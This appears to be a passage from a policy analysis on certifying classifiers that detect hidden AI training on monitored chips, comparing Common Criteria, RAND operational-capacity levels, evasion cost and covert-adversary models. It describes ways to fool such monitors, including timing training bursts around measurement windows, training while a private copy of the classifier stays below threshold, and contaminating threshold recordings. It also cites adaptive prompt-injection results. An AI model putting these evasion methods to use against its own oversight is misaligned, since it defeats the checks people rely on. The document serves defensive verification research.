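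Once inspectors believe that a chip is running inference, they may want to know what model it is running. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses detailed performance counters to investigate this. According to its code repository (sept-usc's *Wave*), the system checks whether a model is at least as large, or at most as large, as the operator claims. Xu, Gong and colleagues tested the check on maximum size against one kind of evasion, with one undisguised case and 13 disguised ones. Rahman and Tajdari put the overhead of reading the counters at 1,200–5,300%, which means that a program takes 13 to 54 times as long to run. An inspector could perhaps tolerate that slowdown for occasional spot checks, but not for continuous monitoring, and an operator who knew when the checks took place could comply during them.

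### Letting the attacker move last

Machine-learning defences often pass a fixed set of tests and then fail against an attacker who studies them. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, got around thirteen published defences whose designers had tried to test them against adapting attackers. More recent results are similar for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent will read. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which attackers who chose their attacks after seeing the defence beat twelve defences, with success rates above 90%. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), some defences that had stopped nearly all the fixed attacks let through up to 50% of the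 adaptive ones.

Workload classifiers might hold up better than image classifiers. An attacker can change a few pixels in an image with almost no effort, while every disguise reduces the training an evader can do. This is a reason to expect evaders to sacrifice a lot of training, but it does not show that evasion will fail.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence "has been completely specified", using knowledge of it. If the designers then change the defence, the new version needs to be tested with a new adaptive attack. By that standard, Rahman and Tajdari tested the Round 4 classifier adaptively but not the one they recommend, because they stopped after the defender's last change. Certifiers would have to freeze the classifier first and end the test with the evader's attempts.

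The same paper recommends choosing the best attack separately for each input, which for a workload classifier is a training job. Suppose the classifier catches disguise A 90% of the time on one job and 30% on another, and catches disguise B 30% of the time on the first job and 90% on the second. Each disguise is caught 60% of the time on average, but an evader who uses the better disguise for each job is caught only 30% of the time. A laboratory can find this only if it records results for every combination of job and disguise.

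### What a rateable test would record

To turn an evasion test into an attack-potential rating, a laboratory would have to record at least the following:

- how long the evaders worked before a disguise succeeded, including the time they spent on ideas that failed;
- their skills, and whether a less skilled person could repeat the disguise from written instructions;
- what they knew about the classifier, whether they could see its scores, and how many times they could rehearse;
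- the chips and other equipment they needed;
- every variant they tried, with the number of runs and the number that escaped;
- the version of the classifier, its alarm threshold, and its false-alarm rate at that threshold;
- how much useful training each disguised run achieved compared with an undisguised one;
- which readings the testers assumed to be genuine.

Rahman and Tajdari cover the equipment well and the evader's knowledge in part, but they do not report working time, expertise or evasion cost. The 117 GPU-hours of experiments count only chip time, and the two researchers may have spent days or months on the ideas. Their claim that disguises based on slowing training down would be uneconomic for the largest models is plausible, but they give no measured cost to support it. They also list detection rates for each round without the matching false-alarm rates, so a reader can't tell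 whether the classifier got better at recognizing disguises or just flagged more workloads of every kind.

The missing entries could change a grade. Suppose the attack that evaded the classifier 94% of the time needed an expert (6 points in the generic Common Criteria table), sensitive knowledge of the classifier (7), easy access (1) and standard equipment (0). If the expert found the attack within a day, the total is 14, and the classifier could reach AVA_VAN.3 at most. If it took three months, the total is 24, and AVA_VAN.4 is still possible.

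A laboratory would also object that the same two people built the classifier and attacked it. The evader in the first four rounds supposedly lacked the classifier's internals, but the people who designed its disguises knew how the classifier worked. Their disguises may therefore have been better than an outsider's, or worse, since they could easily overlook the same weaknesses when attacking the classifier as when building it. Common Criteria deals with this by having a separate laboratory attack the product after the vendor has finished testing. Rahman and Tajdari have published the code for their workloads and disguises, and Gargiulo and Kulp have released their recordings, so an independent team could start on such a test without building everything again.

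## The five factors applied to a state that hides training

A laboratory could record everything that an attack-potential rating needs, even though the published tests of workload classifiers did not. Whether the rating would then reveal anything about a classifier's resistance to a state is a separate question. The argument for carrying the method over from chips and firewalls has three premises and a conclusion:

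1. Testers can score an evasion by the effort it takes.
2. Effort is what limits the adversary in question.
3. The score still holds where inspectors install the classifier.
4. The score therefore shows how strong an adversary the classifier resists.

The conclusion follows from the premises, with the usual caveat that testers may have missed an easier evasion. But the premises are questionable, especially the assumption that effort limits the adversary, which is fair for card thieves but doubtful for governments.

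### When an evasion counts as successful

To score the effort behind an evasion, testers need to know when the evasion has succeeded. This is not obvious for a classifier that keeps classifying the same training run for weeks.

A single missed reading is too low a threshold for a successful evasion. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught 98.9% of 30-second stretches of training, so it missed about one in 90. If misses were spread evenly, an undisguised training run would produce one within about 45 minutes. If that counted as success, the evasion would score 0 and the classifier would fail every level.

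Practical monitors combine readings for this reason. Kimpson's monitor raises an alarm only when it flags three of five consecutive readings. In a day of testing, training alternated with permitted inference on the same chip, in episodes of five seconds to four minutes. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that the recording captured in full, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted activity, but the chip was idle for all except half an hour. There were no false alarms during that half hour of inference, but a test this short is still compatible with a true rate of up to 6.3 an hour at 95% confidence.

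Counting whole runs is more sensible, but then it matters whether the same disguise keeps working. The classifier detected about 43% of training in the hardest white-box family that Rahman and Tajdari tested. If this were the chance of catching each run, and the runs were independent, an evader who needed five runs would get all of them past the classifier with probability 0.57⁵, or about 6%.

However, the 43% is an average over three variants, measured on 30-second stretches. It could come from one variant that the classifier always catches and two that it catches 14% of the time. An evader who chose one of the better disguises would then have about a 47% chance (0.86⁵) of getting five runs through. If a given program either always escapes or never does, a program that escapes on the first run will also escape on the next four.

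A treaty partner mostly wants to know how much forbidden computation the other side could do. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) worked this out in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* for an inspector who has only a trustworthy power meter and a declaration of the permitted work, which they assume the operator carried out. Every operation uses energy, but the amount depends on the number format, the data and the voltage, all of which the operator controls. The inspector has to accept any energy total that the declared work could have used at its least efficient, so the operator can run that work as efficiently as possible and use the rest of the energy for hidden work.

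Suppose the declared work takes *C* operations, each costing between *r*(low) and *r*(high) joules, and a hidden operation costs at least *r*(hidden). The number of hidden operations is then at most

[(*r*(high) − *r*(low)) × *C* + Δ*E*] / *r*(hidden),

where Δ*E* is the uncertainty about the energy that goes to everything else, such as cooling. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

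On NVIDIA's A100 chips, the limit on hidden work was 1.16 times the machine's capacity in the worst case. It can exceed capacity because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. A schedule designed to match the energy of honest work hid at least 0.41 of capacity. The limit fell to 0.059 of capacity when the inspector had the most additional information, including results from re-running the declared work under observed conditions.

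Ten thousand A100s can perform at most about 3.1 × 10¹⁸ operations a second in a common 16-bit format. An American executive order, rescinded in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. If the site hid 0.41 of its capacity, it would reach that total in about two and a half years. It would take ten and a half months at 1.16 and about 17 years at 0.059. Real training would take longer, since chips seldom run at their peak speed.

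A treaty could count an evasion as successful if it hides more than a set amount of computation in a set period, with less than a set chance of detection. Testers can score the effort behind such an evasion, so the first premise still holds. But they would have to include the extra chip time the disguise requires, and the parties would have to negotiate all three numbers.

### Expertise, equipment and time

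A state that trains large models already employs machine-learning experts and owns the chips. If an evasion requires an expert, or experts in several fields, the state can easily assign them. Most disguises are programs that run on the monitored chips, so they need only standard equipment, and the state could buy or build anything else.

Expertise and equipment can still add up to 17 points. Suppose an evasion takes a month and requires experts in several fields, several kinds of bespoke equipment and moderate access, but no secret knowledge. It scores 4 + 8 + 9 + 4 = 25, so a classifier that a well-funded national laboratory could defeat in a month could hold AVA_VAN.5, the top level.

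Expertise may limit a state a little. Few people have experience evading workload classifiers, and a government that wants to keep the project quiet can't advertise for them. Each person it recruits might also reveal the project to the other side. But the table scores only the skill an attack requires, and has no entry for the risk of a leak.

If an expert needs more than six months to evade the classifier, with public knowledge, unlimited access and standard equipment, the evasion scores 25 (6 for expertise and 19 for time), however much longer it takes. That is above the range of attacks a product must resist under AVA_VAN.5, so a classifier could earn the highest grade even if one expert could defeat it in seven months. Few thieves would spend that long on a bank card, but a government can fund a program for years, and the forbidden training run may take months.

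A government can also divide the work. Seven machine-learning experts score the same 6 points for expertise as one, because they share a field. If they can split a seven-month search evenly, they finish in a month, and the extra staff alone lower the evasion's total from 25 to 10 (6 for expertise and 4 for elapsed time). If elapsed time means calendar time, a laboratory that takes staffing into account would have to use the lower total. No search splits perfectly, but a team can easily divide up the variants of a disguise it needs to test.

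CCMB offers a partial solution. Whoever writes the security requirements can specify the attacker's level on each factor, instead of only a band for the total. A treaty could specify an evader with experts in every relevant field, any equipment and full knowledge of the classifier. Those three factors would no longer earn points, leaving only time and access to score. The rating would then mainly show how many months of expert work the classifier had withstood, which is a more modest claim than the full score but easier to believe.

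### Is white-box access a disaster or the normal case?

Knowledge of the target can add 11 points, more than any other factor except time. Two tactics in Rahman and Tajdari's white-box round show how an evader can use that knowledge.

The classifier relied partly on readings from stretches of five seconds or more, so one tactic was to train for four seconds across the boundary between two five-second stretches. The chip then spent 40% of the ten seconds on training, but less than half of either stretch. Another tactic used a private copy of the classifier. The program trained while the copy's estimated probability of training was below 0.30, and switched to other work when the estimate rose. An operator could avoid wasting the time between bursts of training by using it for permitted inference, if there was any to run.

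Rahman and Tajdari treat white-box access as the result of a stolen classifier, which they consider a disaster. The only worse case they describe is one in which the thief also replaces the classifier with a backdoored version and compromises the monitored hardware. If they are right, white-box results describe an extreme case, and an ordinary rating could assume that the evader doesn't know how the classifier works. That assumption is reasonable for a cloud company, which doesn't have to tell its tenants how it monitors them.

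White-box access is a more convincing default between rival states. A government that lets a foreign program judge its data centers will want to check that the program doesn't leak secrets and isn't rigged to produce accusations. It can't do this without examining the classifier, so the negotiators would hand over what Rahman and Tajdari's evader had to steal. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which proposes open-source monitoring hardware for AI chips, similarly says that a classifier's logic is hard to keep secret from a state, and that secrecy is infeasible under some agreements that rely on an open mechanism. Berghoff and colleagues also cite a principle from cryptography that security assessments should assume as little secrecy as possible.

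Keeping the check secret still has some value, because an evader who doesn't know how it works, and who fears discovery, has to guess whether a disguise is good enough. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* predicts that this will make imitation much more difficult.

Inspectors could also disclose the whole program but keep random choices secret, such as when each measurement starts. If five-second stretches begin at unpredictable times, some will contain all four seconds of the training in Rahman and Tajdari's tactic. A spy can't steal a start time before the inspector's device has randomly chosen it. This method would probably be less effective against an evader who continuously watches a private copy of the classifier.

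A leak can invalidate a rating that assumes the classifier is secret, whereas a rating that assumes white-box access can err only by understating the classifier's strength. It would be safer to score knowledge of the classifier as public, and to add a second score for an evader without access if the parties want one.

Requiring the inspectors to disclose the classifier can lower the level it supports, as an invented example shows. Suppose an expert (6 points) takes one month (4) to develop an evasion, using critical knowledge of the classifier (11), easy access (1) and standard equipment (0). The total is 22, which is compatible with AVA_VAN.4 if no lower-scoring evasion works. If the treaty requires disclosure, knowledge scores 0, the total falls to 11, and the classifier supports only AVA_VAN.2.

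Even 11 may be too high, because someone who can read the classifier will probably need less than a month. If a week is enough, the total is 1 + 6 + 1 = 8, and the classifier fails every level.

### Access as the risk of discovery

The example also depends on calling access easy. CCMB notes that an attack may take considerable effort offline and only brief access to the product, which fits an expert who develops the disguise on unmonitored chips. The operator also owns the data center, so unlimited access would be just as natural a description. On the other hand, a forbidden training run may spend months under the inspectors' instruments, and more than a month of access normally counts as difficult. The reading that testers choose can change the grade:

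| Access in the example | Score and highest level if the classifier is secret | Score and highest level after disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (0 points) | 21; AVA_VAN.4 | 10; AVA_VAN.2 |
| Easy (1 point) | 22; AVA_VAN.4 | 11; AVA_VAN.2 |
| Difficult (10 points) | 31; AVA_VAN.5 | 20; AVA_VAN.4 |

A disclosed classifier gets a high grade only if access is difficult. The case for awarding the 10 points for difficult access depends on the inspectors, because needing long access hinders an evader only if it risks discovery. Window of opportunity may therefore be the most important factor for a treaty, even though the table gives it fewer points than time or knowledge.

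Rehearsal exposes a state to little risk. Unless the treaty covers every chip, engineers can test disguises on a few that nobody monitors.

The forbidden run itself is riskier, at least for a state that wants to appear compliant. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "covertly adversarial" for contexts in which attackers will spend substantial resources but still want to avoid discovery. Inspectors can increase such a state's risk of discovery long after the run. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests storing usage logs and checking them again whenever the classifier improves, so a disguise would have to fool future versions as well as the current one. If yearly checks were independent and each had, for illustration, a 20% chance of exposing an old violation, the chance of exposure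 within five years would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

Storage need not prevent this. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their detector worked almost as well after they reduced the sampling rate of their power recordings 256-fold. At two bytes a sample, the reduced recordings would take up about 7 gigabytes per chip per day. However, a later classifier might need the discarded details.

None of this restrains a state that is about to abandon the agreement or doesn't care who knows. For such a state, the rating should include no points for the risk of discovery. The table doesn't measure that risk directly. It scores days of access and copies of the product, but a treaty partner wants to know how likely inspectors are to notice a violation before the violator benefits from it.

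An evader may also need only a very short window. Kimpson's method sets its alarm threshold using some of its recordings of permitted work. Kimpson added 18 five-second readings of training, a minute and a half in total, to the 340 readings that set the threshold, which covered less than half an hour. With the resulting threshold, the monitor missed every reading from a run in which hidden training shared the chip with inference and neither program paused. It raised no additional false alarms and still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training, so a simple test with ordinary training would not have revealed the problem.

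If inspectors prevent the operator from training during the recording, the window of opportunity becomes "none" and the calculation no longer includes the attack path. The rating would then depend on how carefully people supervise half an hour of measurement at each site, and a laboratory can't certify that supervision in advance.

### Does the score hold at the data center?

A laboratory's score is useful only if the classifier behaves in the data center as it did in the test. In a rare check of this, Kimpson took two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp and ran them on new recordings from the same model of chip.

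The classifier that learned from disguised training caught all three runs in which training shared the chip with inference, but it flagged 100% of *prefill*, the permitted stage of inference in which a model reads the user's prompt. The classifier that learned only from honest work flagged just 2.4% of prefill but completely missed the most difficult hidden run. An inspector could not have predicted which result to expect from how the classifiers were built. Kimpson's equipment used a different sampling rate and filtering, which may explain part of the failure, but equipment could differ between treaty sites too.

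Inspectors could instead record the permitted work at each site. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are fairly optimistic about this approach. They expect much of the inference in data centers to consist of a few types of workload, each with a recognizable signature. A model probably produces much the same chip activity whether it answers questions about sports or cybersecurity, so inspectors could examine the code while the model handles harmless data, without seeing anything secret.

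Kimpson's results support the idea only if inspectors record for long enough. In an exploratory check, a monitor with a reference recorded over a few minutes flagged 11% of the rest of the same run and 29% of the same kind of work on other days. With recordings from several days, the false-alarm rate on inference was 0.6% per reading. These figures come from one small model on one chip. A busy data center would have many more kinds of permitted work to record, and a laboratory's score would not cover a monitor that inspectors refit at every site.

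A state may also have an easier way to cheat than fooling the classifier. Berghoff and colleagues expect a reasonable attacker to avoid the AI system if another attack achieves the same goal with less effort, and to reconsider attacking it once defenders block that other route. A state could, for example, forge the readings or use an undeclared data center. A laboratory that tests only the classifier can't calculate the lowest total across all these routes.

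The score can also fall after certification if somebody publishes the evasion. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) applies a similar table to cars, and in its examples, changes in what experts know move the combined score for time and expertise by up to 16 points. An allied government could have the same effect by privately sharing a working disguise, and the inspectors would have no reason to doubt the certificate.

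### A sentence for the certificate

Nobody appears to have published an attack-potential scheme for workload classifiers. The closest precedents concern other machine-learning systems. *SoK* (2024), which covers cameras in self-driving vehicles, uses an attack-potential table and scores knowledge by whether the attacker has white-box, grey-box or black-box access. A scheme for workload classifiers could score knowledge the same way.

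*RMF* (2024) measures an attacker's effort against machine-learning models by combining attack time, computing resources and the number of steps. But its attack time is the seconds a computer takes to run a known attack. For a state, the weeks people spend inventing the attack are probably the larger part of the effort, and the Common Criteria time factor is meant to include them.

The premises support a narrower claim than "this classifier resists a state". A certificate could word that claim as follows, with invented figures:

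> On A100 chips read by the inspectors' own probe, version 3.1 of the classifier flagged at least 95% of day-long runs that used 5% or more of a chip's capacity for training. It did so for each of 12 families of disguise, and wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of permitted chip-days. Experts in machine learning and chip hardware attacked the classifier for three months with full access to it, and found no successful evasion that scored 18 points or less.

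Here, an evasion succeeds if it brings the detection rate for such runs below 95%. The 18 points consist of 8 for experts in several fields and 10 for three months, with 0 for knowledge, access and equipment. ENISA also expects laboratories to spend about three months testing a new smartcard chip for the top level. Yet the result would support only AVA_VAN.3 for a classifier that the evader can read and rehearse against freely.

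The testing needed to support the sentence seems feasible. Testing twelve families, with 59 runs without a miss for each, takes 708 day-long runs, or about a week on 100 chips. Measuring the false-alarm rate takes longer, because observing 30 errors at a rate of 0.1% requires about 30,000 chip-days of permitted work, or a month on 1,000 chips.

At a site with 10,000 chips, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per chip-day means about ten false alarms a day. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads inspectors to investigate but does not establish a violation. The certificate should also specify what an alarm means. Kimpson's monitor detects undeclared work of any kind, and it flagged every reading from a run that did the calculations for training but discarded the updates, so that no model resulted. The certificate for a classifier that looks specifically for training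 would need to define an alarm differently.

An evader could stay just below the 5% threshold on every chip. With 10,000 A100s at their peak speed, it would need about 20 years to reach 10²⁶ operations. With 100,000 chips it would need two years, so the parties would have to set a lower threshold for larger sites.

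## Grading by type of adversary or by the cost of cheating

An attack-potential score describes a particular attack, but treaty negotiators worry mostly about who might carry it out. They could grade a classifier by the kind of adversary it stops, by how much disguising hidden training slows it down, or by whether a state that fears exposure would still risk cheating. Each approach already exists in a neighboring field, and each handles some aspect of state adversaries better than the Common Criteria table, which doesn't distinguish between attacks that score 25 points or more.

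### Operations from $1,000 to $1 billion

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organization RAND examined how an AI company can prevent the theft of a trained model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without restrictions. RAND sorted attackers into five *operational capacity* (OC) categories by the resources behind a single operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the definitions and applies them to the theft of research ideas.

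| Category | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | one, with limited expertise | several days | $1,000 | hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | one, broadly capable | several weeks | $10,000 | professional hackers working alone |
| OC3 | ten experienced professionals, or one insider | several months | $1 million | criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
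| OC4 | 100, from several professions | a year | $10 million | state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | years | $1 billion | the most capable states, for their top priorities |

Each category has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5. The claims are more hedged at the higher levels. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations.

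To decide what each level requires, RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting outdated software to bribing staff. Experts rated how feasible each attack was for each category of attacker, on a scale of 1 to 5. RAND then generally assigned a defence against an attack to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 for that attack. Eight of the attacks were feasible only for OC4 or OC5. Higher levels also require more independent layers of security, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

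This scale continues well past the point where attack potential stops. An OC3 gang has ten experienced people for several months, which can be enough for an attack worth 25 points, and two whole categories lie above OC3. (FIDO's levels for fake faces put everything over a week into one class.)

RAND also explains why the price of an attack can mislead. A new way to break into the Chrome browser might cost an estimated $500,000, but a state that routinely develops and stores such tools pays far less to use one again. Attack potential has the same problem, because it counts the effort of developing an attack as if the attacker started from scratch.

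The OC categories classify operations, and one state can run operations in several of them. The leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. If treaty drafters name "a state" as the adversary, they also need to specify how high a priority cheating would be for that state. A secret program to train a frontier model could plausibly be a top priority, which would make it OC5.

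The evidence for this grading is weak. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND considered SL5 unachievable in 2024. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a design for SL5 facilities, with one-way data links and fixed software, but does not provide test results.

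The security levels also assume that defenders control their own premises. RAND warns that a company will have a much harder time defending itself if its own government's intelligence services use state power against it. Treaty inspectors would start in that position, because their classifier would be in the other side's data center. Negotiators could borrow the attacker categories, but they would need different defenses.

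### Evidence of tampering

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorts adversaries specifically for monitored AI chips:

- *Commercial actors* want to avoid licence fees or reporting rules. They mostly attack the logic of the system, for instance by changing firmware or restructuring workloads to evade a classifier.
- *Well-resourced non-state actors* can also attack selected chips physically, for example by disturbing the voltage while a chip checks its licence.
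- *Nation-states* have laboratories that can edit a chip's circuits with an ion beam or reverse-engineer the whole chip.

No monitoring hardware is certain to withstand the last group. Ansari argues that it doesn't need to, because editing thousands of chips one at a time is economically implausible even for a state. Against commercial and non-state actors, the hardware only needs to make cheating more expensive than complying. Against a state, an attack should leave evidence that inspectors can find later by cutting open sample chips or noticing gaps in a chip registry. Ansari calls this *tamper-evident assurance* and compares it to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks declared nuclear material with inspections, remote surveillance and environmental samples.

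This standard is sensible for chips and sensors, and much easier to meet than absolute security, but it transfers only partly to classifiers. A disguise is a program, so a state can copy it to 10,000 chips as easily as to one. Ansari recognizes a similar exception for backdoors that a state inserts during design or manufacture, which spread through an entire production run. Running a disguised program also doesn't break any seals. Signed firmware and secure boot, which Ansari suggests using against commercial actors, can protect the monitoring software, but they don't reveal that an ordinary training program is imitating inference. The only physical evidence may be the recording of the chip's activity, so the tamper-evident part of the system should include the sensor and the stored recordings.

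Ansari rates workload classification as usable today where operators cooperate. He considers it a strong fit for domestic regulation, but applicable to treaties only "with caveats". One caveat was that nobody had systematically tested classifiers against deliberate evasion. Rahman and Tajdari published such a test two months later.

### The price of a disguise

A disguise usually wastes computation. If it multiplies the compute that a training run needs by *k*, an operator with a budget of *C* operations gets

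*C* / *k*

operations of useful training. With a budget of 10²⁶ operations and *k* = 2, that is 5 × 10²⁵. To do the full amount of training on the same chips, the operator would need 200 days instead of 100.

The waste can also be expressed as a delay in capability. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the compute that language models needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that pace, an evader can make up for the waste by waiting 8 × log₂ *k* months for better algorithms. The wait is eight months for *k* = 2 and about 4 to 14 months for the range of 1.4 to 3.3 implied by Gargiulo and Kulp's measurements. The conversion is rough because progress may be faster now, or slower under a treaty that also limits research.

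Grading by evasion cost avoids RAND's objection to prices. A state has to invent a disguise only once, and reusing it takes little effort. But the disguise uses extra compute on every chip for every day of training, however experienced the state is. If the state has money but can't get additional advanced chips, this overhead reduces what it can train.

However, the slowdown from a disguise means little unless the disguise works. One of Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises split the optimizer update into small pieces. Their detector caught it every time, even when they had trained it only on undisguised work, so an operator would have lost speed for nothing. None of their four disguises reliably escaped the final version of the detector, so the slowdown needed to do that is unknown.

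A laboratory should therefore report the smallest *k* that brings the detection rate below a stated level. Like the rating of the lowest-scoring attack path, this minimum reflects only the attacks that testers tried, so the true minimum may be lower.

The main objection is that a determined state may simply pay the cost of cheating. Rahman and Tajdari cite a study of covert cryptocurrency mining, which predicted that miners could hide by mining less, at the expense of their profits. That loss may well deter a miner, but a government may want the model at almost any price. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Multiplied by 3.3, these come to about $260 million and $660 million, both within the budget of an OC5 operation. Newer frontier models may cost far more, but a government may also expect a greater advantage from them.

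Still, the overhead matters even to a state that is willing to pay, because a longer run gives others more time to discover it. Suppose there is a 1% chance each week that a whistleblower or a foreign spy exposes the project. The chance of exposure is about 13% over 14 weeks, and about 25% if the disguise doubles the length of the run. A state can still cheat when *k* is large, but it has to train less or accept a higher risk of exposure.

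### A cheater who fears exposure

Cryptographers have a formal model of cheaters who weigh the risk of being caught. Aumann and Lindell (2009), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, study parties who distrust one another but want to compute a joint result from their private data. Most earlier work assumed either that dishonest parties would follow the instructions while trying to learn secrets, or that they would do anything at all. A *covert adversary* falls between these two, willing to cheat but anxious not to get caught. Aumann and Lindell believe this describes many commercial, political and diplomatic settings.

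They measure protection by a *deterrence factor*, ε, between 0 and 1. If a strategy lets a party cheat successfully with probability *p*, the others must catch it with probability at least ε × *p*. The requirement scales with *p* because a party that behaves honestly 99% of the time can be caught at most 1% of the time.

In their two-party protocol, one party prepares, say, ten encrypted copies of the computation. The other picks one at random to use and opens the remaining nine to check them. If the first party has tampered with one copy, it escapes detection only if the other party picks that copy, so ε is about 9/10. This figure follows from the protocol's design, whereas for a classifier, testers would have to estimate the chance of detection by experiment.

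Whether a given chance of detection is enough depends on the stakes. Let *g* be what a state gains from hidden training, *L* what it loses if inspectors catch it, and *d* the probability that they do. If the state keeps its gain either way, cheating is a bad bet when

*d* × *L* > *g*.

If detection wipes out the gain, the condition is easier to meet:

*d* × *L* > (1 − *d*) × *g*.

If the loss is twice the gain, for example, inspectors need a detection probability above 50% in the first case but only above 33% in the second. Aumann and Lindell compare the first case to a bank robber who may keep the stolen money after getting caught. A trained model is similar, because a state can copy the weights before inspectors arrive. A treaty should therefore assume the first case unless inspectors can expect to catch the training run early. Under that assumption, even certain detection will fail to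 deter cheating if the loss is smaller than the gain.

False alarms weaken deterrence further. If a compliant state faces a probability *f* of wrongful punishment, cheating raises its risk only from *f* to *d*, and the condition becomes

(*d* − *f*) × *L* > *g*.

Aumann and Lindell require that a protocol almost never accuse an honest party, because otherwise a real cheater could blame an anomaly in the protocol. A workload classifier can't meet this requirement by itself. Suppose 100 of 10,000 sites cheat, and the classifier flags 95% of the cheating sites and 1% of the honest ones. It will raise 95 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so an accused state can truthfully reply that most alarms are false.

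A treaty should therefore define *d* as the probability that a violation is both flagged and confirmed. If the classifier flags 95% of violations but investigators can confirm only half of those, *d* is about 48%. Other governments may also need to see proof before they impose any penalty. *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015) explains that in the original cryptographic model, the victim can't prove the cheating to others. Asharov and Orlandi addressed this in 2012 by letting the honest party produce a proof that any third party can check. Signed recordings that other states can analyse themselves might partly serve the same purpose in a treaty.

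To supply the technical half of the inequality, a laboratory would have to report:

- the chance that the classifier flags a violation of a stated size before the run ends, for the best disguise the testers found;
- the chance that it flags a compliant site over the same period;
- how early in the run the alarm usually comes.

Accuracy on 30-second stretches of readings does not directly provide any of these. The other half of the inequality, *g* and *L*, is political. Governments would estimate them differently, and *L* may be close to zero for a state that is about to leave the treaty anyway.

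The model does capture one advantage that inspectors have over a company guarding its weights. If a company stops 99% of attempted thefts, 100 independent attempts still have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and one success is enough for the thief. A state that cheats covertly, however, increases its risk of discovery with each violation. If each violation independently has a 20% chance of discovery, inspectors have about an 89% chance of detecting at least one of ten violations.

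### One classifier, four grades

Suppose that one expert with full access to a classifier takes three months to find a disguise that works, and nobody has found an easier or better one. The disguise doubles the compute that training needs. Inspectors would have a 40% chance of confirming a violation over the whole run, and a 2% chance of wrongly confirming one at a compliant site.

| Method | Grade for this classifier | What a laboratory can measure | Adversary it describes |
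|---|---|---|---|
| Attack potential | 16 points, so AVA_VAN.3 at most | effort, with some judgement about skill and time | none in particular |
| Operational capacity | may stop OC2, but not OC3 | results from a test team of the stated size | one with given resources |
| Evasion cost | *k* = 2 | lost training speed, for the disguises tried | none in particular |
| Covert adversary | deters a state whose loss would exceed 2.6 times its gain | *d* and *f*, but not *g* or *L* | one that fears exposure |

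The 16 points are 6 for an expert and 10 for three months. That much expert time is beyond an OC2 operation, which has one person for several weeks, but well within an OC3 operation. The figure of 2.6 is 1 / (0.40 − 0.02), assuming the state keeps the model.

The methods can also rank classifiers in opposite orders. Suppose a proficient person can defeat classifier A in an afternoon, but only with a disguise that multiplies the compute by ten. Defeating classifier B takes several experts more than six months, but their disguise adds only 5%. Classifier A scores 3 points and fails every AVA_VAN level, while classifier B scores at least 27 and can hold AVA_VAN.5. A state with OC5 resources will probably find both disguises. With the same compute, it can then get a tenth of its normal training past classifier A and about 95% past classifier B. If both disguises are equally likely to escape detection,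 a treaty partner should prefer classifier A despite its lower score.

### Combining the measures

These methods fit together because they supply different parts of one calculation. Operational capacity can set the resources, *r*, of the team that attacks the classifier. For each level of evasion cost *k*, the laboratory then reports *D*(*r*, *k*), the lowest detection probability among the disguises that the team found and that multiply compute by *k* or less. A state that keeps its model has no good way to cheat with those disguises if, for every *k*,

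[*D*(*r*, *k*) − *f*] × *L* > *g*(*C*/*k*),

where *g*(*C*/*k*) is the value of the training that remains after the overhead. The laboratory measures *D* and *f*, and each government can use its own private estimates of *g* and *L*.

Suppose the team finds one disguise with *k* = 1.4 that inspectors catch 80% of the time, and a second with *k* = 3.3 that they catch 30% of the time. Let *G* be the value of the undisguised run, and assume value is proportional to useful training. With a false-alarm probability of 2%, deterring the first disguise takes a loss of at least 0.92 *G*, and deterring the second takes at least 1.08 *G*. A state facing a loss equal to *G* would therefore reject the first disguise and use the second. If the laboratory had published only the lowest *k*, or only the detection rate for the first disguise, the other side would have misjudged the risk.

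The size of the test team limits which categories the parties can measure. By RAND's figures, an OC3-sized test would cost about $1 million and an OC4-sized test about $10 million. Major powers could afford either, though for the OC4 test they might struggle to find 100 qualified people whom both sides would trust with the classifier. Nobody is likely to spend $1 billion and several years on an OC5-sized test, so the parties would have to extrapolate to that category or rely on expert judgement.

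## How far certified ratings can be trusted

An attack-potential rating is a prediction that nobody below a stated strength will break a product. The certification body makes it after a few testers have attacked the product for some weeks or months. Laboratories have made such predictions under Common Criteria since about 2000, long enough to compare some of them with what outside researchers later found.

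### Two flaws in highly rated chips

The two best-documented failures both concern Infineon, one of the three largest makers of secure chips.

The first, known as ROCA, affected RSA keys. The owner of an RSA key has two large secret primes and publishes their product. Anyone who can split the product back into the primes can read the owner's messages and forge the owner's signature. Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017), in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, showed that Infineon's software library gave every prime the same form:

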